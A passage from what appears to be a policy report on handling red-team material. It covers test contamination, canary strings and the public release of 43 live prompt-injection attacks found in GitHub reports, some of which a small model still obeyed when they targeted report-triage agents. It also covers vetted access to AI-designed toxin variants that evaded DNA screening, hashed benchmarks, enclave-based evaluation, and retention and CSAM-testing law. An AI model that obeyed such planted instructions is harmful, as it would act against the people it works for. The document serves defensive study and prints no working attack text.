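Suppose a model refuses 95% of the public prompts and 70% of the new ones. The 70% figure is the better guide to how the model will behave with real attackers. But it is hard to make the new prompts as difficult as the public ones, and if they are more difficult, training data doesn't explain all of the 25-point gap.

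JailbreakBench allows a rough version of this check, because 55% of its requests were new and the rest came from older public datasets. Chao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about equally often on requests from each source, so the models showed little sign of having learned to refuse the older ones. But the older datasets were still quite new when developers trained those models. By 2026, all of them had been public for years, giving newer models more exposure to them.

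In a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination has the opposite effect. A model that has memorised the answers to WMDP will look more dangerous than it is. This error still carries risks, because a developer could restrict a harmless model, or dismiss a worrying score as memorisation when the model does have the knowledge.

Using the same dataset for training and testing makes the test results less reliable. Chao and colleagues wanted developers to train on their prompts, but also wanted to rank models by how well they resist attacks. A model trained on the prompts can rank higher without resisting other attacks any better. Dataset makers could avoid this by publishing half of the prompts for training and keeping an equally difficult half private for testing.

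Red-team transcripts show an AI assistant giving in to harmful requests, and a model trained on them as ordinary text could learn to do the same. Ganguli and colleagues worried that people would train harmful models this way on purpose, but it can also happen by accident. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes mentioned details invented for the company's experiments on deceptive AI, because published transcripts of those experiments had got into the training data. Developers therefore can't assume that such material will have no effect just because it is a small part of the training data.

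### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that dataset makers put in their files so that developers can leave those files out of training. A typical one has 32 characters, each chosen from 16 possibilities, so ordinary text will practically never contain it by chance. Before training, developers search the collected text for known canary strings and discard any document that contains one.

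This depends on the developer cooperating and on the string staying with the data. Someone who copies 20 prompts into a blog post, translates the dataset or merges it into a larger one will probably leave the string behind. If the string appears only in a repository's introductory file, a search may discard that file and keep the prompts, so putting the string in every record is safer.

The evidence on whether developers respect canary strings is thin and fairly old, but not encouraging. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, contains one. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. Users later got at least one other company's model to reproduce the BIG-bench string.

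A model that can recite a canary string must have been trained on text containing it, since there are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible strings of that kind. But that text may have been an online discussion of canary strings rather than the test questions. A model that can't recite the string may still have been trained on the data, either because the copies lacked the string or because the model didn't memorise it. Outsiders would learn more if developers published the list of strings they filter out and the number of documents each one removed.

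Canary strings can also make dangerous material easier to find. Anyone who knows the string can search the web for copies that still carry it, including copies the dataset's makers didn't post. This hardly matters for a list of insults, but it is another reason not to rely on a canary string to protect a weapons procedure.

### Releasing live attacks

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the hidden instructions they had found on GitHub, including all 43 attacks on other people's AI agents. They released the attack text exactly as they found it, because developers could not otherwise test their agents against what real attackers write. They removed usernames, replaced any passwords or access keys with placeholders, and warned readers never to give the text to an agent that can take actions.

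Nakibly and Babo had stronger reasons to publish than they would have had for one more set of laboratory jailbreaks. Real examples were hard to find. Of the 123 passages that matched their list of suspicious phrases, 116 were false alarms. Without real examples, a developer would have to guess what attacks look like and would probably build a poor detector. The attacks were also already public. When the researchers checked on 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, some in reports that the project's maintainers had closed months earlier.

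Publishing the dataset still carries risks because it gathers scattered attacks in one place and preserves the text of eight that someone had since deleted. Seven of these were posts in the attacker's own repositories, and the targeted project had removed the eighth. Some of the text also still works, at least on one small, fast model, which carried out eight attacks. Seven of those targeted agents that sort incoming reports. Companies are likely to choose small, fast models for that job because the agent has to read every new report.

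Nakibly and Babo also acknowledged that naming the targeted projects could draw attention to weak ones. They judged this acceptable because most of the attacks targeted projects whose agents had already been studied in public research. For the other projects, they could have warned the maintainers first and left the names out until the maintainers responded.

Publishing a file of live instructions to AI agents carries an unusual risk, because an agent might read the file and follow one of them. A person will see the warning at the top, but a coding agent searching the repository might open the file directly. Security researchers often share computer viruses in locked archives and publish the password alongside, so that nobody runs one by accident. The same method would suit this dataset. Any developer could still open the archive, but agents and the programs that collect training text usually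 wouldn't.

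## Giving vetted people access to restricted material

A locked archive with a published password keeps programs out, but any person can use the password to open it. To share a dangerous record with only some people, its holder has to check who is asking, and may also want to limit what recipients can do with it.

### From a tick-box to a sealed database

The weakest control is a page of terms that readers must accept before they download a file, because someone planning a fraud will simply accept them. The page does show honest users what the owner considers misuse, give the owner grounds to complain if a company ignores the terms, and stop simple programs that collect text from the web.

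With a gated download, the owner also asks readers to identify themselves. This deters people who don't want to leave a trace, and lets the owner contact users later if a record turns out to be more dangerous than it looked. But if nobody checks the details, people can get access with a false name and a free email account.

A stricter owner reviews each request and makes successful applicants sign an agreement. The *Data Access Application Guide* from SOMAR, an archive of social media data, describes one such process. Depending on the dataset, applicants may have to supply a data use agreement, papers from an ethics committee, or evidence that they have handled sensitive data before. Successful applicants get a link to the data and work on their own computers. The review should catch most impostors, but after that the archive depends on people keeping their word. A researcher may pass the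 files to a colleague or lose a laptop. An owner who gives each recipient a slightly different version can trace a leak to its source but can't recover the leaked copies.

Reviewers also approve some people who mean harm and refuse some who don't. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a dataset and five of them mean harm. A reviewer who spots four of the five and wrongly refuses 10% of the other 995 lets in one attacker and turns away about 100 honest researchers. Refusing that many honest researchers may be justified to protect a weapons procedure, but it would be absurd for a list of insults.

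To prevent copying, the owner can have researchers work in a secure environment, where they use the owner's computers and take away only results that the owner's staff have checked. This works well for a collection of 100,000 prompts, which nobody can memorise, but badly for a one-page procedure, which a reader can remember or photograph on the screen. The owner also has to pay for the computers and the checking, and researchers have to wait for both.

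The strictest option is to answer questions about the material without showing it to anyone. SecureDNA, a free system that checks orders for synthetic DNA, works this way. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that SecureDNA encrypts both the customer's order and the database of dangerous sequences, then compares them in encrypted form. The customer's designs stay private, and nobody can read the database as a guide to what is dangerous. An attacker might still learn something by submitting many sequences and noting which ones the system flags, so the operator of any such service needs to limit queries and watch for odd patterns. A query system also answers only the questions its designers planned for. It could report how many transcripts in a collection mention a certain chemical, but a researcher who wants to know why an attack on a model worked has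 to read the transcripts.

Controls that keep the owner involved also let the owner oversee how people use the material, which isn't possible once the owner has sent out a file. Carter and Butchello (2026) argue in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that managed access allows this kind of oversight of a tool, as well as making misuse less likely.

### What a gate on Hugging Face checks

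Many red-team datasets sit on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The owner of a gated dataset there receives each applicant's username and email address, can ask additional questions, and can admit everyone automatically or decide case by case. The site does little to confirm who applicants are, so gating can range from a tick-box to a careful review.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The bank holds 1,554 requests for malicious software, taken from four public benchmarks and sorted with the help of five AI models. Young and Moody planned to wait until the final version of the paper was ready, then give access to "bona fide researchers" who study refusals, safety training or the inner workings of models. Users may not train a model to produce more malicious code. The paper doesn't define a bona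 fide researcher, and it leaves the details of the access process to a separate policy file.

This gate can't stop much, because every prompt in the bank was already public. Young and Moody also release their labels openly, and point out that other researchers could use them to rebuild a companion set of 388 prompts from its public source. Researchers could probably rebuild most of the main bank the same way. The gate may still help keep the collection out of training data. It also gives the maintainers a list of people to contact if they have to remove prompts, which they promise to do within 30 days if an original benchmark's author asks.

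Light access controls suit this bank because it contains requests for malware but no malware. They would be a poor way to protect new jailbreaks that still work or a model's correct answers about pathogens.

### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft and its partners set much stricter controls on access to the results of a red-teaming exercise in biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could produce a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, were preparing a case study for a workshop. They used freely available AI tools to design thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin and found that the software missed almost all of them. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

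The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reported that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told Horvitz at the workshop that he probably shouldn't distribute the paper. The team instead followed computer security practice and, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers.

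On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. The team then tested the patches on altered versions of 72 proteins to see whether they worked for more than ricin, and the toolmakers improved their software further. Around July 2024, the team told the members of an international association of DNA companies about the weakness and where to get the updates.

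Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell during the months it kept its work secret. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth telling. A red team could use the same test, because telling such people adds little to what they can do. The test covers only ability, so the red team would also need to consider their intentions.

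Wittmann estimated that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years, far longer than the repair. Some advisers wanted full openness so that other people could build defences, while others wanted the team to share nothing. The team submitted a paper to *Science* without the most sensitive details. The Tech reported that the journal rejected it because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he was trying to prevent bad actors from doing so. But the journal had good reason to object, because readers who can't repeat a test have to trust that the patches worked.

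The team responded by putting more in the paper and giving the rest to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, to share with people it had vetted. *Science* accepted this and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Officials had failed to set up a similar system for the bird flu papers, but they had only a few months and no organisation ready to run it.

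Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, described three tiers of restricted data on the podcast:

- the altered protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught
- the code for the whole process

The second tier is more dangerous than the first because it identifies the sequences that got through. For each item, the team assessed how much it would help an attacker beyond what was already public. On that basis, the team published a good deal that it had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024.

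Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Alexanian wanted most applicants to be approved. They need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Anyone the committee refuses gets a list of reasons and can respond.

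Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review in perpetuity, and a trusted successor will take over if IBBIS can't continue. This addresses a common problem with papers that offer data "on request", where the authors change jobs and stop answering. IBBIS can also declassify data when the risk subsides.

Neither Microsoft's accounts from October 2025 nor the team's follow-up paper of July 2026 gives the number of requests made or granted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee grants most requests, refuses most or has few to consider. IBBIS could publish these figures without revealing anything about the proteins. Vivli, a platform for sharing data from clinical trials, goes further. Its *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists each refused proposal by title, with the company that held the data and the reason for refusal. Titles might reveal too much in biosecurity,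 but totals and general reasons would not.

The system has other weak points. One of the paper's authors works for the organisation that controls access to its data, so the committee needs members who have no stake in the paper's reputation. Researchers' promise not to disclose the data could also hinder criticism. The agreement should state that a researcher who finds a mistake in the restricted data may say publicly that it exists and how much it matters.

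The follow-up will also test the provision for declassification. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the patched software could recognise the altered sequences when a customer ordered them in short pieces. Two of the four screening tools reliably recognised even very short pieces without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that still function and evade the patched software.

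These results make the original data look less dangerous, at least for now. But the team again withheld its supplementary data and directed readers to IBBIS. This seems reasonable for a record of what each tool missed, which could help someone choose a supplier or exploit outdated software. The case for restricting the oldest sequences is weaker, and a fixed review date would prevent them from staying restricted by default.

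Other toolmakers and testers now have a more regular way to exchange such findings. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a consortium founded in 2024 has written data-sharing agreements for this purpose and is setting up a permanent working group. The group is needed because a weakness in one screening tool often affects others, much as one jailbreak can work on several companies' models.

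### Publishing a test without its answers

An evaluator may want to let anyone test a model's dangerous knowledge without vetting them or giving them the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Websites store passwords this way so that they can check a password without keeping a readable copy.

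Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and the answer is "ouagadougou". The evaluator publishes the question and

stored value = hash(question + answer)

A developer gives a model the question, combines its answer with the question, and applies the same hash function. If the result matches the stored value, the answer is right. If the model outputs "bamako", the result is completely different, so the developer learns only that the answer is wrong.

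Including the question in the hash, which cryptographers call salting, forces an attacker to hash a long list of likely answers again for each question. Otherwise, the attacker could hash the list once and compare the results with every question in the test.

Bricman also describes how several experts could write such a test together without showing anyone their answers:

1. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers.
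2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can, and hash these answers too.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or for which the hashes don't match.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without ever seeing what they agree on.

The method fails when an attacker can guess the answer. For a yes-or-no question, two attempts are enough. There are about 195 capital cities, so a computer could try them all almost instantly with an ordinary hash function. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function, which takes one processor core about a minute per attempt. Trying every capital would then take just over three hours. A list of 100,000 chemicals would take 69 days on one core, but an attacker who rented 100 cores could finish in 17 hours.

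A language model makes guessing much quicker. An attacker can ask it for the 50 most likely answers and check them in under an hour, even if its first answer is usually wrong. This matters especially for jailbroken models, because someone who gets dangerous advice from one often can't tell whether it is correct, and a public set of hashes would confirm the correct parts. Reporting only the total score doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can vary one answer at a time and see whether the score changes.

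Hashed answers have to be short and exact, such as the standard name of a chemical, so the method can't grade an explanation. In the example above, "Ouagadougou" with a capital letter would fail unless everyone agreed to use lower case. The method also doesn't stop a developer from lying about a model's score.

The questions stay readable, so they may be an attention hazard. Bricman considers hiding the sensitive ones among many harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% and still have missed all the dangerous ones. A hashed test is most useful for obscure facts whose questions reveal little, and there may not be many such questions.

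### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

A developer that tests its own model on a hashed benchmark still sees the questions. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions private as well can't send them to a commercial model without showing them to its developer, and the developer won't hand over a model that was very expensive to build.

A secure enclave is a protected area of computer hardware that could let an evaluator test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the software, then check that the fingerprint matches it. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions only after this check.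 The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The first trial was a rehearsal of the procedure, using material that needed no protection. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old public model, on a public set of biology questions. The test itself took less than two hours, and a later paper adds that it used only five rows of the dataset.

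The later paper, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), reports a more serious attempt, which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on private prompts from MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private prompts, on content that would be harmful in Singapore. The paper gives no safety scores, so it is evidence only about the procedure.

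An enclave protects its users as long as the company that runs the computers and the company that makes the chips don't work together against them. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the computers, and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. Some of the code that ran the model was also private to Google, because rewriting it with public software would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evaluators had better protection than a promise not to keep logs, but they still had to trust Google a good deal. The paper, half of whose authors work at Google, acknowledges these limits.

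An outside cloud company and an independent signature check would remove some of this dependence. Larger models will be harder to handle because they need many chips working together, and the trial used only one chip. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now bigger obstacles than computing power.

Enclaves also don't protect the evaluator's own copies. AVERI's staff ended up with the prompts and the answers, and had to store both safely. Google can't fix a failure it hasn't seen, so after such a test the evaluator still has to decide what to tell the developer. The evaluator could describe each failure in general terms, as MLCommons does, or reveal a few prompts and retire them from the benchmark.

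### Who gets left out

Vetting tends to favour people who work for large institutions. A researcher at a famous university has a recognisable email address, an ethics committee, and lawyers to read the agreement. An independent tester, or a lecturer at a small college in Malawi, may have none of these and still be the person who would find the flaw. SOMAR may ask for ethics papers that such applicants cannot easily get. Access to models is even more unequal. Trask and colleagues write that developers tend to share their most advanced models only with evaluators with whom they have deep relationships.

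Storage rules add to the cost. FABBS (2026), a federation of American behavioural and brain science societies, commented on the security requirements in a draft NIH policy and their effect on researchers. The policy would cover nearly all NIH-supported research that produces human data. A large university can spread the cost of a secure computer system over hundreds of projects, but a small one might have to build its own for a single study.

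Slow review can also do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that a proposed system of tiers for biological data might have restricted much of the early research on the coronavirus, including work on how mutations helped it to enter cells and escape antibodies. Distant laboratories with no contacts on the committee would probably have waited longest. A committee can reduce this risk by promising an answer within a few days during an emergency, but only if it has enough reviewers.

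Defenders of vetting reply that it needn't depend on prestige. IBBIS accepts applicants without an affiliation if they can explain why they have none, and it gives reasons when it refuses someone. Automated systems can avoid the question of prestige because they treat every user alike. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that free screening may allow regulation in countries that had held back to avoid putting their own DNA companies at a disadvantage. Enclaves might also let a developer work with an evaluator it doesn't know well, since neither has to reveal its secrets to the other.

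These replies are only partly convincing. A rule that lets in unaffiliated researchers helps them only if reviewers apply it, and IBBIS has not published the figures that would show whether they do. For now, enclaves need lawyers and engineers whom small groups can't afford. The evaluators in the 2026 trial were a specialist institute and a rich country's government, so its success is weak evidence of how a small university would fare.

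Still, giving everyone access would be a bad remedy when the material is a correct weapons procedure, because its misuse would harm people in poor countries too. A fairer system would restrict less material and check people better. Affiliation is a convenient but weak sign of trustworthiness, since a university employee can leak a file as easily as anyone else. A committee could accept a reference from a researcher it already knows, pay for a secure connection so applicants needn't build their own, and report its refusal rates by country and type of institution. If it refused 5% of applicants from large universities and 40% of independent researchers, it would at least have to explain the difference.

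## Storing, keeping and destroying the records

Vetting outside researchers achieves little if several hundred of the owner's employees can open the same file. AI developers publish a good deal about how they protect model weights, the parameters that make up a model, but they rarely say how long they keep red-team transcripts or how many people can read them. So anyone setting up a store for such records mostly has to adapt general guidance on sensitive data.

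### Inside the organisation

Testing software tends to save everything. Microsoft's PyRIT records prompts and replies in a database, which may be a file on the tester's computer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, writes a log of each run to an ordinary folder. A dangerous reply may therefore be saved on a laptop and copied by an automatic backup before anyone has read it.

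Sorting records by hazard lets an organisation spend most of its effort on the few that need it. Suppose an automated run leaves 20,000 transcripts, of which 40 contain something seriously dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 400 harmless transcripts for people to read and miss two dangerous ones, which would go into the general store, where anyone on the project could open them. It is safer to sort by the subject of the test first, and keep everything from a test on pathogens in the strictest store until a specialist has cleared it.

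The most restricted store needs its own encryption keys. If one key opens every store, someone who steals it from an engineer working on rude replies can also read the pathogen transcripts. Access can depend on a person's task as well as their project. The engineer who blocks a jailbreak needs the prompt, the specialist who judges the danger needs the reply, and their manager may need only a count of cases.

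A log of who opened which record, and when, helps the organisation notice misuse. If someone who usually opens five transcripts a day opens 900 on a Sunday, the organisation should ask them why. The log can also leak. If it stores search terms or the first lines of each file, it holds some of the same dangerous material with weaker protection.

Contractors make all this harder because they often work on their own equipment and for several clients. Ana had a copy of her exchange with the chatbot in her own notes from the start. Her client could have required her to work on its system, with downloads disabled and her access ending on her last day. Contractors' employers can be careless too. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which supplies human feedback for AI training, had left confidential client documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open.

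Red teams also send dangerous material to other companies when they use commercial models as graders. Sending 1,000 replies to each of eight outside services would create 8,000 more copies, each kept under that service's own rules. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept data from business customers' programs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic kept conversations that its filters flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years. Such filters are designed to catch material like red-team transcripts, so if a team deleted its own copy after three months, another could remain at Anthropic for 21 months more. A grader that runs on the team's own computers avoids this problem, though it may be less accurate.

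Each extra year of storage adds to the risk of a leak. If a company has a 1% chance each year of leaking its records (an invented figure), the chance of a leak over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a contractor and a grading service also keep copies for ten years, each with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of the three leaks is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

The deletion date for each part of a record should depend on how long that part stays useful. A jailbreak template may be useful in regression tests for years, but the harmful reply it produced has little use once a specialist has judged it. A team could then delete the reply and keep the template.

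Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where the file is and leaves the contents on the disk. NIST, the US standards agency, describes three levels of wiping: clearing, which defeats ordinary recovery software; purging, which should prevent recovery even in a laboratory; and destroying the device. A company that rents storage can't physically destroy the disks, but it can encrypt each project with a separate key and later destroy every copy of the key. This makes the backups unreadable too, but not screenshots or spreadsheets that someone exported before the deletion.

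Courts can override a deletion date. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and the company had to go on saving them until September.

### Why companies involve lawyers

The prospect of a lawsuit also affects who runs the tests. If a company finds a flaw and doesn't fix it, the other side could use the test records as evidence. In the United States, the company may be able to keep those records out of court through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain how a company might arrange its red-teaming to qualify in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. No court had ruled directly on the question when they wrote, so their advice rests on cases about other kinds of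 investigation.

Most courts decide whether a communication is privileged by asking what its main purpose was. A test of whether a hiring tool discriminates has a good claim to privilege if it is run so that a lawyer can advise on discrimination law. A general test of how well a chatbot behaves is unlikely to be privileged, even if a lawyer attends every meeting. Eichen and colleagues recommend two separate exercises, preferably by different teams, with an outside law firm directing the legal one. The retailer Target took a similar approach after a data breach, running one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a court accepted that the lawyers' investigation was privileged.

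A company can lose the protection by sharing the results too widely. Eichen and colleagues advise it to share them with as few people as possible, include only those who deal with the legal risks, and track who receives each document. A security officer would give much the same advice. But the engineer who has to fix the flaw may not count as one of those people, and then has to work from a summary or wait for permission.

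Keeping reports privileged makes a company considerably less open. Giving a report to a regulator can end the privilege, and even sharing a summary may expose the full report and related documents. Eichen and colleagues conclude that it is safest to tell regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible. A company that follows this advice has a legal reason to withhold even results that pose no hazard, such as the number of attacks tried. It may also find it hard to warn other developers.

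Legal privilege protects a communication but not the facts in it. Opposing lawyers can still question an employee about what the model did, even if the employee learned it only from a privileged report. This limits how much a company can hide in court, but it does little for outsiders who don't know about the test. A company could reduce this secrecy by using privilege only for specific legal questions and running its weapons and hacking tests as ordinary safety work. That would also fit the law better, because some governments now require developers to publish the results of such tests.

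### How long the law requires companies to keep records

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If they do, they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the redacted information for five years.

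METR checked the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report, but SB 53 does not require an outside check. The law's retention requirement covers only what a company removed from a document it had to publish. If a transcript was never in the draft, the company may delete it at any time.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep enough detail about their tests and results for someone else to repeat the tests. They would have had to keep it for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. The earlier rule would have given auditors much better evidence, but it would also have created long-lived collections of working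 attacks, because repeating a jailbreak test requires the jailbreaks used in it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter has the longest retention period of the three.

| Rule | What a company must keep | For at least |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Information redacted from a required publication | 5 years |
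| RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from a required publication | 5 years |
| EU code | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU code | Information about a serious incident | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |

The code mostly requires companies to keep descriptions, which can usually be written without the dangerous material. A company could record that a reusable template worked on 34 of 50 attempts, who judged the replies and what the company did next, and then destroy the replies. But it couldn't check those judgements later. A digital fingerprint of a deleted file helps only if someone else still has a copy to compare with it.

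The code says that the report a company gives the EU's AI Office on each model should include random samples of inputs and outputs from its evaluations, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. This improves oversight, but it also puts another copy of whatever the samples contain in a government office. The AI Office should receive the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. For an American developer, the most likely reason for such a redaction is that the material concerns nuclear weapons. The public gets at most a summary, with material removed to protect safeguards and commercial secrets.

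### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created. Lawyers call it "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with certain information about nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. The definition makes no exception for private individuals who work something out from library books.

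The government relied on this rule in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents, but a judge still blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

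The uncertainty matters to red teams because a language model works much as Morland did, by combining public facts. If a tester gets a model to produce a correct weapon design, the transcript may count as Restricted Data as soon as it appears. The tester probably can't tell, since only someone with a security clearance knows what is still secret. The criminal penalties mostly apply to people who pass on such data intending to harm the United States or having reason to believe that doing so will harm it. A careful tester is therefore unlikely to go to prison, but a company would still take a legal risk by storing the transcript on a rented server and sending it to outside graders.

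Developers avoid holding nuclear secrets by letting the government do the testing. Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff attacked Claude in a secure environment and later gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about reactors or medical isotopes, for example. Anthropic used the list to build a filter without holding the secrets behind the signs. In a preliminary test on artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones.

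Anthropic does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests, so outsiders can't tell how much help any version of Claude gave before the filter was in place. OpenAI has acknowledged that nuclear tests of its own used only unclassified information, which limited what they could assess. A public score from such a test can offer reassurance only about a model's handling of unclassified information.

British law can cover a wider range of technical material. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019 the law has named academic research as a reasonable excuse, so a university team with a transcript about explosives can cite that defence. Red teams have had no comparable defence for images of child sexual abuse.

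### Why testing for abuse images can be a crime

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) creates legal trouble as soon as a test produces it, whereas most other dangerous output does so when someone misuses or spreads it. A British tester who gets a model to generate a realistic abuse image has committed two offences, making an indecent image of a child and possessing it, and deleting the image straight away doesn't undo the first.

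Developers therefore tend not to test directly for one of the failures people most want them to prevent, even though the need for such tests is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the British law of that name. The percentage increase in the factsheet implies that the charity found only 13 the year before.

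*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) opens by imagining a chief executive, researcher or start-up founder arrested because users made such material with their model. Releasing a model without testing it may therefore carry a real legal risk too. But a company can only guess whether anyone would prosecute it for what its customers do, whereas it can be fairly sure that a successful test would produce an illegal image.

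### Britain's testing defence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates both an offence that could apply to red teams and a power to protect them.

The offence concerns "CSA image-generators", which are things made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Home Office says the law is aimed at offenders who tune AI models for this purpose, often by training them on abuse images, and will not criminalise AI developers.

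The wording is still broad enough to worry a tester. A red team that retrained an open-weight model to see how easily its safeguards could be removed would be adapting it. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so a jailbreak written to get abuse images out of a chatbot could plausibly count too. Another part of the act extends the ban on "paedophile manuals" to advice about creating such images, which might cover a detailed report on how a safeguard failed. People charged over a manual have a defence if they can prove they had a legitimate reason for having it.

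The image-generator offence has a similar defence for anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that testing safeguards prevents crime, but it would be doing so in court, after the test, and few companies would run a testing programme with that legal risk.

The government accepted that existing law was blocking useful work. *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. The bill originally allowed for a defence covering only CSAM, but the government widened it to include other material, such as extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared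 without consent, and advice on grooming.

The resulting power lets the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. It covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone has built or adapted it to do so. The listed offences include making, possessing, showing and distributing images, so regulations could let a tester hand the evidence to the developer, which a defence limited to possession would not allow.

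Under the act, the minister chooses the testers. A government memorandum on the UK Parliament website refers to organisations with a legitimate need to test or investigate the technology. When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, they gave AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. A university group or a freelance tester could apply in principle, but the act does not entitle them to approval.

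The regulations or the minister can set conditions on an authorisation, and the minister can also gain powers to vary, suspend or withdraw it. Breaking a condition can become a crime punishable by a fine, and testers may have to pay fees to cover the government's costs. The act doesn't specify how to store the results or when to destroy them. Conditions on storage and destruction would matter most to a red team, because an authorised tester's archive would be one of the few lawful collections of new abuse images outside the police.

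A British company that tests directly for CSAM has no more legal protection than it had before the act, because the older offences of making and possessing abuse images still apply. The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but there was no sign by early December that the government had used it, and the minister in the Lords had said that Parliament would have to approve the rules. The image-generator offence was not yet in force in August.

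### The position in the United States

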